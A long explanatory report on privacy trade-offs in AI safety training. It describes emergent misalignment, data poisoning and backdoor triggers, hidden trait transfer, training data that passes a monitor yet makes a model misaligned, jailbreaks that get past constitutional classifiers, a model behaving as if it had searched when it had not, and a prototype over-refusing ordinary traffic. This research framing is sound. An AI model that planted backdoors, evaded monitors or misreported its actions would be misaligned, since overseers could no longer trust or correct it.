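One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so post-training can't be the only cause.

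Soligo and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a model learns to be malicious in general more easily than it learns to be malicious only when writing code. Either solution can fit the 6,000 examples, but they found the general one more stable and a better fit to the data. The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made malicious character would make the general solution easier to learn.

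Reddy and colleagues looked in the gradients for the connection between insecure code and harmful answers. They paired insecure and secure code examples at random and checked which example's gradient was more similar to those of the misaligned model's harmful answers. The insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so a developer couldn't rely on this signal as a warning before training.

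Several remedies reduce emergent misalignment on the standard questions. In OpenAI's experiments, at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code to cause it, so mixing in good examples can prevent it. A little further training on benign examples also reduced it considerably, even when those examples came from another field. Other teams have had success by suppressing the misaligned features.

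Another remedy, inoculation prompting, uses the same logic as the teaching control. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and behaves normally when the instruction is absent.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in three of these remedies: mixing in good data, further benign training and inoculation prompting. Earlier work by Dubiński and others had found that all three suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but that the misalignment could return when a prompt resembled the training data.

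### When clean data fails to dilute bad data

Adding broader data, a natural response to the problems of narrow data, works poorly against some kinds of deliberate poisoning. In poisoning, an attacker slips examples into a training set, which can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the amount of clean data made no difference. In a corpus the size of the one used for *Deep Ignorance*, 250 documents would be about one in every 1.6 million.

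Dilution works in other cases. An attacker who poisons less than about 5% of the data for preference training fails to create a universal backdoor. Dilution also works in Friedrich and colleagues' image generators, where the rate of unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images in the training data. Training for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe images doubled the model's exposure to them but raised its rate of unsafe output only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

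The difference may arise because every safe picture trains an image generator to make safe pictures, while a clean document that doesn't contain the trigger can't teach a language model to ignore the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make a backdoor possible. They told one copy of Qwen3 8B to always answer in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on these sequences, and it still answered ordinary questions in English.

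Next they added 100,000 number sequences that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the original 5,000 sequences did not have this effect. Training on 20 times as many sequences from the German-speaking copy, with no clean data, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

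Someone who always has milk in their coffee and always gets a stomach ache afterwards can't tell whether the coffee or the milk is to blame. A few mornings of black coffee without an ache would point to the milk. The clean sequences in the experiment serve the same purpose as the black coffee, because they show the model the same task without the name or the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The numbers a and c describe how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

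L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

A name is a small part of a prompt, so c is much larger than a, and without clean data the model links the behaviour to the task. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives these results:

| Clean examples added | L |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 5,000 of the same task | 63% |
| 100,000 of the same task | 76% |
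| 100,000 of an unrelated task | 3% |

The team chose the constants for illustration, so the fact that the formula's result was close to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula. The prediction about unrelated data is a better test. When ordinary instructions replaced all the clean number sequences, the German answers disappeared.

Another experiment is more relevant to safety. Its poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under an inoculation prompt, which developers add as a safeguard. In this case the prompt was an instruction to care only about passing the marking script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before any fine-tuning. When honest answers under a normal prompt made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed at about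 4.5%, so the inoculation prompt had become a trigger for misaligned answers.

Most of these experiments used two small language models and poisoned data that the researchers had built themselves, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. Unrelated data also usually weakened the effect. Still, the results suggest that a company can't assume good examples of the same task will dilute bad ones.

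### What screening can miss

Developers usually check fine-tuning data for harmful content before training on it. These checks catch obvious threats and weapon recipes, but Clarke and colleagues' poisoned sequences would pass any check on their content. Training a model on the poisoned sequences alone and testing it would reveal little, because the behaviour appears only when the model is also trained on the clean data.

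*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar failure. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences still became misaligned. This transfer seems to require both models to start from the same base model. That limits the danger from outsiders' text, but a company that trains new models on the output of its older ones is still at risk.

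Ordinary-looking prose can also get past a monitor. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that, after repeated attempts against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, Claude wrote training data that passed it and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Size, variety and character

Data minimisation mainly affects the size of a dataset, and size is a poor predictor of safety. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their three models on only 1,000 Alpaca examples, taken from the top or bottom of their ranking or chosen at random. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on the same test as before.

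| Model | Before fine-tuning | Lowest-scoring 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest-scoring 1,000 | Random 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.75% | 1.5% | 36.75% | 63.75% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 0.75% | 26.25% | 47% | 61.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 26.25% | 45.5% | 61.75% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples instead of 10,000 made two of the models safer and the third less safe. The choice of examples mattered far more than the number. The lowest-scoring sets made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, although this test does not measure over-refusal.

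The variety of the fine-tuning data doesn't by itself determine whether a model stays safe either. Secure and insecure code are equally narrow subjects, but only the insecure code made models malicious. In the Dolly dataset, narrow tasks were safer to fine-tune on than broad ones.

The examples' implications about the assistant's character best explain the code experiments, since the teaching control changed little apart from those implications. They explain the loss of refusals less well. A fond description of parenthood does not suggest malice, though thousands of quick, obliging answers may teach a model that its job is to do whatever it is asked. A list of numbers also seems unlikely to imply anything about character to a human reader.

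Owain Evans, who worked on both the insecure-code and the German-numbers experiments, suggested in an interview with Qureshi that narrow good training might lead to broader good behaviour through the same mechanism. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data is an encouraging example.

The insurer therefore has no safety reason to collect more claims than it needs, but it does have reason to keep whatever makes an answer's purpose clear. It also has reason to test the finished chatbot on subjects far from insurance, with some questions laid out like its claims forms, to see how fine-tuning has changed the rest of the model's behaviour.

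## What user conversations and red-team records add to safety training

Developers get records of people misusing a chatbot from red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose, and from ordinary users' conversations. Data minimisation mainly affects the users' conversations, because a person invented by a red-teamer has no privacy to protect. Personal details are harder to remove from records of misuse than from insurance claims. An insurer can delete the names from its claims and still train a chatbot to find the date and the cost, but in a record of misuse, the details that identify someone may also show whether the request was harmful.

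### From flag to training example

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to find out where her former husband lives. Over the next few messages she explains that he has stopped paying child support and that they have a court hearing in March. An automated classifier flags the conversation as possible stalking.

A classifier that detects stalking needs a user's messages, preferably all of them, because a stalker and a harmless user could ask the same first question. If it flags a user, the company holds a new record that the user may be a stalker, even before any person has read the messages.

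A reviewer then checks the flag and needs the context that the classifier may have misread. The family dispute that clears her is also the most private part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to businesses using the company's most capable models, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

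Once a reviewer labels a woman's conversation, perhaps as "harmless, legal dispute", it becomes training data. A classifier can learn from the text and the label. To train the chatbot itself, the company also needs a good reply, which a contractor or another model can write. Neither use needs anyone's name or the date of the hearing. But the text has to keep the dispute, which distinguishes her from a stalker, even though her former husband might recognise her from it.

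Corrected false alarms like this one are useful for the same reason as the look-alikes that reduce over-refusal. In its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic asked users to let it train on their chats and promised that this would help its systems flag fewer harmless conversations.

Deleting a chat has a limited effect once training on it has begun. Under the policy in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a user deletes will not be used in future training, but it stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

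### How many conversations reveal a rare misuse

Suppose a kind of misuse appears in a share p of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of n conversations contains it is

(1 − p)^n

If one conversation in a million is of a given kind, the chance of finding no examples is 37% after one million conversations and 5% after three million. The number of conversations a company can search at any moment depends on how long it keeps them. The table assumes 100,000 new conversations a day.

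| Kept for | Conversations held | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million misuse | Chance of missing a one-in-100-million misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 7 days | 700,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 30 days | 3 million | 5% | 97% |
| 5 years | 183 million | Almost 0% | 16% |

A company that stores nothing can still check each message as it arrives and catch the kinds of misuse it already recognises. Stored records matter when an investigator learns of a new trick and wants to see how people have used it. If the investigator learns of it at the end of June, logs kept for 30 days will contain only June's examples.

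One example is rarely enough to learn from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), assumes that its audit would detect a new kind of model misbehaviour once it had appeared ten times in the sample. A company would need about 16 million conversations, or more than five months of traffic in the table's example, to have a 95% chance of collecting ten examples of a one-in-a-million misuse. With a sample of about 700,000, Williams and colleagues could be confident of catching new misbehaviour only if it was more common than about one in 35,000.

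The formula probably underestimates the chance of missing misuse in real logs, because it holds only if the stored conversations are a fair sample. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most people to opt out of training. If such people are half as likely as everyone else to allow training on their conversations, the misuse will be about half as common in the conversations the company can use. The chance of missing it in three million conversations then rises from 5% to 22%.

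### Misuse spread over weeks

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for four things, nine days apart: a list of small animal charities, a thank-you letter from one of them, a form that collects bank details, and a polite reminder to donors who haven't paid. Each request could come from a charity volunteer. A company that deletes conversations after seven days never holds more than one of the four. If it kept them for 30 days, it would have all four when the last one arrived. But if the fraudster waited three weeks between requests, even 30-day logs would never hold more than two.

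The company also has to know that the requests came from the same person. That requires an account number or similar identifier, which de-identification removes. Storing a random half of all conversations, otherwise a sensible way to hold less data, would keep all four requests only one time in 16.

Anthropic uses this argument to justify storing conversations with its most capable models. Its examples include a jailbreak that uses hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and espionage or extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves stolen business login details and is difficult to detect without monitoring a customer's traffic for abnormal behaviour.

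OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same case, and includes the risk of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. Neither announcement gives the number of attacks that checks on linked records catch and single-message checks would miss, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### What real users do that testers miss

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how teachers tested chatbots with how people later used them. On an online course, 87 university educators built 214 chatbots. Of these, 36 reached their intended users, who had 902 conversations with them. For each chatbot, the researchers listed the kinds of use that came up after release and checked whether the builder had tried them.

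Builders had tried 91% of the routine uses but only 6 of the 23 hostile ones, such as trying to get the chatbot to write an assignment. In 92% of the cases where a chatbot wrongly gave away an answer, its instructions already prohibited this. Builders who tested more did not have fewer failures. These are small numbers, and professional red-teamers should do better than teachers, who naturally imagine a cooperative student, though professionals can also test only what they think of.

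Jailbreaks show a similar gap. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that real users' attacks contained a wider range of tactics than earlier collections of jailbreak templates, and combined more tactics per request than attacks generated by the automated methods of the time. Automated attackers have improved since. Researchers who took part in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) stressed the importance of long, social conversations, whereas most red-teaming studies use single prompts.

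The OpenAI study gives the best measure of what ordinary conversations add. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed training, after automated tools had removed identifying details. To forecast how a newer model would behave, they cut conversations off after a user's message, had the newer model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. After the newer model's release, they compared these forecasts with its behaviour in real use and with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts on which earlier models had failed.

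In this table, the figures for hard prompts are percentages of failures. The other figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Models and type of harm | Hard prompts | Replayed conversations | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

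Across three releases and nine types of prohibited content, 13 failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. The hard prompts suggested that the newer model was worse on violent wrongdoing, but it was better in use. Both methods were wrong on sexual content.

The hard prompts also came from real users, so they differed mainly in being selected for difficulty. If a company tried to minimise its data by keeping flagged chats and deleting ordinary ones, it would lose the representative sample that these forecasts depend on.

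Keeping only flagged chats also loses the harmful ones that the classifier misses. *WildChat* (2024), which describes a public collection of real conversations, reports that one toxicity classifier flagged 8.12% of users' messages and another flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. A company that stored only what the second classifier flagged would lose 42% of the messages flagged by at least one of them, although some of those would be false alarms.

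Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell the two apart, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

But for GPT-5.4, forecasts made by replaying conversations were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

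Some of the benefit doesn't require private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to the release of their anonymised chats. Forecasts based on these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The loss of accuracy is real but modest for data that anyone can use.

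### What staged attacks reveal that logs do not

Some harms are too rare or too new to appear in logs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs in one out of 10 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it, whereas a tester can try to provoke it directly. Old conversations may also be of little use for identifying the risks of a tool that nobody has used yet.

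Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated red-team attackers beat human ones on standard tests, finding more vulnerabilities faster and at lower cost, and cites *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) among the evidence. But Gaikwad objects that these attackers search a list of harms that somebody wrote in advance, so searching harder won't reveal harms missing from the list.

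Gaikwad machine-translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English test, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but translation or grading errors could account for some of it. A small model graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Because the requests came from an existing list, the experiment is better evidence of failures in untested languages than of overlooked kinds of harm.

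User records could help fill these gaps, though probably not evenly. Gaikwad argues that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about harm elsewhere. Flagging may have the same bias. A classifier that works badly in Yoruba will flag few harmful Yoruba conversations, so reviewers will have few examples to improve it with.

Red-team records also tend to end too early. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that testers stop once harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a person could have used it. The reports rarely compare the result with what someone could do using a search engine. A real user may go on to ask why the instructions didn't work. That question is better evidence of danger than the original answer, and it is also much more incriminating for the user.

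### How long companies keep conversations

In 2025, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who allow training on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to decide. heise online's *Opt-out required* calls the arrangement an opt-out and notes that Anthropic, unlike its competitors, had not previously trained on consumer chats.

Anthropic now applies these periods to its consumer products:

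| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Chat that automated systems flag as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback on an answer | 5 years |

The company may therefore keep a score marking the woman's chat as harmful years after deleting the chat itself, which would clear her. It is also unclear how far opting out protects her. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's privacy policy, says the company may still train on chats flagged for safety review. On its own retention page, Anthropic promises not to use previous or new chats for future training once a user opts out, and mentions no such exception.

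ChatGPT users can also opt out of having their conversations used for training, and Williams and colleagues excluded those users' conversations as well as "temporary" chats. OpenAI lets approved businesses keep their content out of its 30-day abuse-monitoring logs, with some exceptions. After written notice, OpenAI may keep and review a particular customer's flagged content if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

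The companies have differed more over businesses' use of the most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept conversations with Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing. The records stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software searches them for patterns, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) emphasised the contrast between the two companies' approaches.

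Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Automated systems send alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready.

Both systems still need software to process the conversations, so they protect customers more from prying employees than from automated analysis. They also give developers less to learn from. An alert marked "cyberattack, severe" may be enough to suspend an account, but developers can't use it to train a classifier to recognise the attack unless the customer shares the text. If businesses don't share their records, more of the real examples for safety training will have to come from consumers, who had no comparable chance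 to negotiate.

### The case for deleting

Lawyers at both companies acknowledge the conflict between privacy and safety. They discussed it on 30 March 2026 at the Global Summit of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agenda entry, IAPP's *ChatGPT, Claude, North* (2026), listed deletion requests among the topics and noted that people were sharing more data with language models.

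Whitford (2026) reports in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* that Anthropic's Mengyi Xu ranked the tension among the "hardest questions" the company deals with day to day. OpenAI's Danielle Kehl said the issues were "converging" in policy debates about young people. One likely reason is that a company that wants to treat children differently has to learn more about all its users to work out which ones are children.

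The most obvious danger of keeping records is a breach. A thief could copy five years of conversations, about 61 times as many as 30 days' worth. In the earlier example, the extra years add little for a one-in-a-million misuse, because 30-day logs already have a 95% chance of containing it. They help far more with a one-in-100-million misuse, reducing the chance of missing it from 97% to 16%. Long retention therefore makes most sense for harms that are both very rare and very serious, but it exposes every user whose chats the company keeps.

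Courts and investigators can also demand records, and both companies allow for keeping them longer where the law requires it. The former husband's lawyer might try to obtain the woman's chat for the hearing, but the company couldn't provide it if it had already deleted it.

A store of flagged chats is much smaller than a full archive, but each record is probably more sensitive. It would contain conversations about crime, abuse and suicide, including some that the classifier flagged by mistake. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of a family dispute or a rare illness can still identify someone.

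People who expect a stranger to read their messages may avoid asking about suicide or a violent partner. They would lose whatever help the chatbot could have given, and the developer would have fewer examples from the people it most needs to serve well. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people chose not to ask.

Developers have reasons besides safety to keep conversations. In Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, predicted that chat data would only become more valuable, which she considered contrary to data minimisation. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, was more hopeful in the same article. He argued that developers can reconcile training with data minimisation by using only the kinds of data that the training needs.

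By that standard, the safety case for keeping conversations for about a month is fairly good. Anthropic chose 30 days for detecting linked misuse of its most capable models. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a model was in use than from one model to the next. They suggest that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts, although changes to the models' instructions complicate the comparison.

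The case for keeping data for five years is weaker. Labelled examples can stay useful that long, because a company can use them to train each new classifier, but they are probably a small share of all chats and rarely need to include anyone's name. Their usefulness doesn't explain keeping years of ordinary conversations from everyone who leaves training switched on. Anthropic gives both model development and safety as reasons for the five-year period, and model development may explain more of it.

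## Ways to train for safety with less personal data

A company can reduce the personal data in safety training without deleting every conversation. It can remove identifying details, limit what a model learns from any one record, train on invented examples, or show staff only summaries of conversations. Each approach protects people at a different stage, and some lose the rare cases that safety training needs most.

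### Scrubbing names and numbers

Scrubbing means finding personal details in text and deleting or replacing them. The simplest detectors are regular expressions, which are patterns that match anything shaped like an email address or phone number. Names have no fixed shape, so finding them usually takes a model that uses the surrounding words.

Replacing personal details with markers damages training text less than deleting them. *PrivacyMind* (2023) gives the example "Alan Gates visited Crescent Vale Medical Center for Hemophilia treatment". Deleting the name leaves a sentence without a subject, and a model trained on many such sentences may learn to write them. Replacing the name with a marker for "name" keeps the grammar. But both versions still include the hospital and the illness, which could identify the patient.

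Even a good scrubber makes many mistakes on a large corpus. If the corpus contains 10 million private phone numbers and the scrubber catches 99% of them, 100,000 remain. A pattern that matches every phone number will also remove the numbers of suicide helplines and poison centres, and a model that has rarely seen the real number may invent one. A developer could avoid removing these numbers by giving the scrubber a list of public numbers to keep.

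*KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, found a trade-off between removing personal information and model performance. It therefore replaced only 16 types of personal detail in its pretraining text, all of which regular expressions could find. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of all sizes repeat a significant amount of personal information from their training data, and offers better detectors for removing it.

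Removing some people's details from training data can make a model reveal other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers gave a fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts and collected the real email addresses it repeated. They deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original base model again. The new model repeated addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds of deletion and fine-tuning before the same prompts produced no new addresses. A company that deletes data only for users who opt out could therefore make other users' details easier to extract.

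Reflection describes how it scrubbed personal details from Beam's pretraining data, but does not report how many it missed or how much text it wrongly removed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam still refused or redirected 87.8% of harmful requests about privacy, the highest rate among the 13 open-weight models tested and close to its own average across all types of harm. Reflection did not compare Beam with an unscrubbed version, and Beam's refusal training covered privacy directly, so the result shows only that a model can refuse such requests well after its pretraining data has been scrubbed.

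Removing personal information from the training copy also doesn't reduce what a company stores. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early collection of attacks on chatbots. The researchers filtered out personal information but also kept the raw data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, so nobody has to find the personal details in it. Suppose a company could train a model many times with a particular record and many times without it. Training involves random choices, so the results would vary. For any outcome, such as the model correctly completing someone's address, differential privacy requires that

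P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained entirely in this way, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome that has a 1% chance when a record is left out of training can have at most about a 7.4% chance when it is included. This also limits attacks that try to discover whether someone's record was in the training data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of a model trained on hospital records, where a successful attack would reveal that someone had been a patient.

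The limit also applies to what a developer wants the model to learn. If only one conversation shows a new kind of fraud, the model can learn very little from it. With k records the factor becomes e^(kε), which for ε = 2 is about 55 for two records and 400 for three. Three records could therefore be enough in theory to teach a pattern, but in practice a model usually needs many more because of how training enforces the limit.

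Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the average to adjust the parameters. Private training first clips each example's gradient, shortening any that exceed a maximum length to that length. With a maximum length of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. For VaultGemma, the noise in each entry had a typical size of 0.61 times the maximum length of a whole gradient, and each batch had about 518,000 sequences. Noise of that size hides the contribution of a single sequence, but not the combined contribution of thousands of sequences that share a pattern.

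### Why rare examples need memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy. Real data often have a long tail, meaning a few common types of example and many rare ones, some of which appear only once in a training set. Such an example may be an anomaly that will never recur, or it may represent a type that will appear again in use. The learning algorithm can't distinguish the two from a single example, so it has to memorise both to do well on the types that recur.

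In Feldman's model, which concerns sorting examples into categories,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ depends on how common each type is. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten categories, a model that memorised nothing would still guess a tenth of the one-offs correctly and get 7,650 wrong. This would raise its error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15%.

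A model trained with strong differential privacy cannot memorise one-off examples, so most of this loss is unavoidable. The loss is also greater for less common groups of people, because their examples are more often rare. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

The theory may not hold exactly for language models, which do much more than sort examples into categories. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also notes it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

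### What VaultGemma lost

VaultGemma gives some idea of how much differential privacy lowers a real language model's performance. The table compares its test scores, out of 100, with those of Google's Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and the larger version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
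| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |

Google describes this as roughly the performance of an ordinary model from five years earlier. The gap is largest on trivia and small on social situations, as expected if private training mostly keeps a model from learning facts that appear in few documents. Gemma 3 also had newer training methods, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

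In return, Google detected no memorised text when it gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages, whereas every other Gemma model in the comparison repeated some. But the guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and the factor for seven copies is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is no real limit. The guarantee is therefore weaker for someone whose address appears on many web pages.

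Private models also tend to make false statements where they lack knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a model twice the size trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it predates the articles.

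They also fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on articles about recent AI products. Its claims were correct 32.9% of the time before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with ε = 8 brought no improvement, with 31.6% correct.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught a small version of GPT-2 some invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it, and with ε = 13 or less it learned none. These counts don't apply directly to larger training runs. VaultGemma clearly learned many facts under a stricter privacy limit, probably because its enormous batches reduce the effect of the noise.

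None of these experiments tested refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, so the harm to safety is a guess based on the loss of knowledge. With private training, a model might still learn from the 500 crisis conversations in the earlier example, since many people in crisis use similar words. It probably would not learn from a handful of conversations in which someone hints at suicide in an unusual way.

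Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning on users' conversations costs less than using it in pretraining too, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it did not noticeably damage what a model had learned in pretraining. Differential privacy may also help when the fine-tuning data are narrow. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes fine-tuning a very small model on 300 short sentences from patient records. The private versions remained better at predicting general text than the version trained without differential privacy, because clipping and noise kept them from fitting the 300 sentences too closely. Stopping ordinary training earlier might have done the same. Google objects that this compromise leaves everyone in the pretraining data unprotected, while users may assume that a model labelled "private" protects those people too.

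### Invented examples from written rules

Synthetic data avoid the problem of rare records because a developer can generate as many examples of a rare harm as it likes, provided someone has thought of that harm. The best-tested case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous ones. Their "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden content, unlike the statement of values that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

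*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules become training data. A model without refusal training wrote requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translated and paraphrased the examples or disguised them with known jailbreaks, and used another model to invent new attacks. They also added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors, not from users. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

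Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a prototype guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on serious attempts, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to use.

An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, blocked 95% of attacks in an automated test, while the chatbot's own refusals blocked 14%. The attacks used techniques the team had kept out of the training data. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Classifiers were harder to fool when they were trained on more examples and more kinds of disguise.

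Human testers still got past the earlier design with two kinds of attack, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful question through a piece of computer code and asks the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looks harmless by itself. Two such attacks also made the model much less capable, cutting its score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce capability less.

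The main fix was to have one classifier read the question and answer together. Later versions also used a first check that took little compute to decide which conversations to examine more closely. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
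|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
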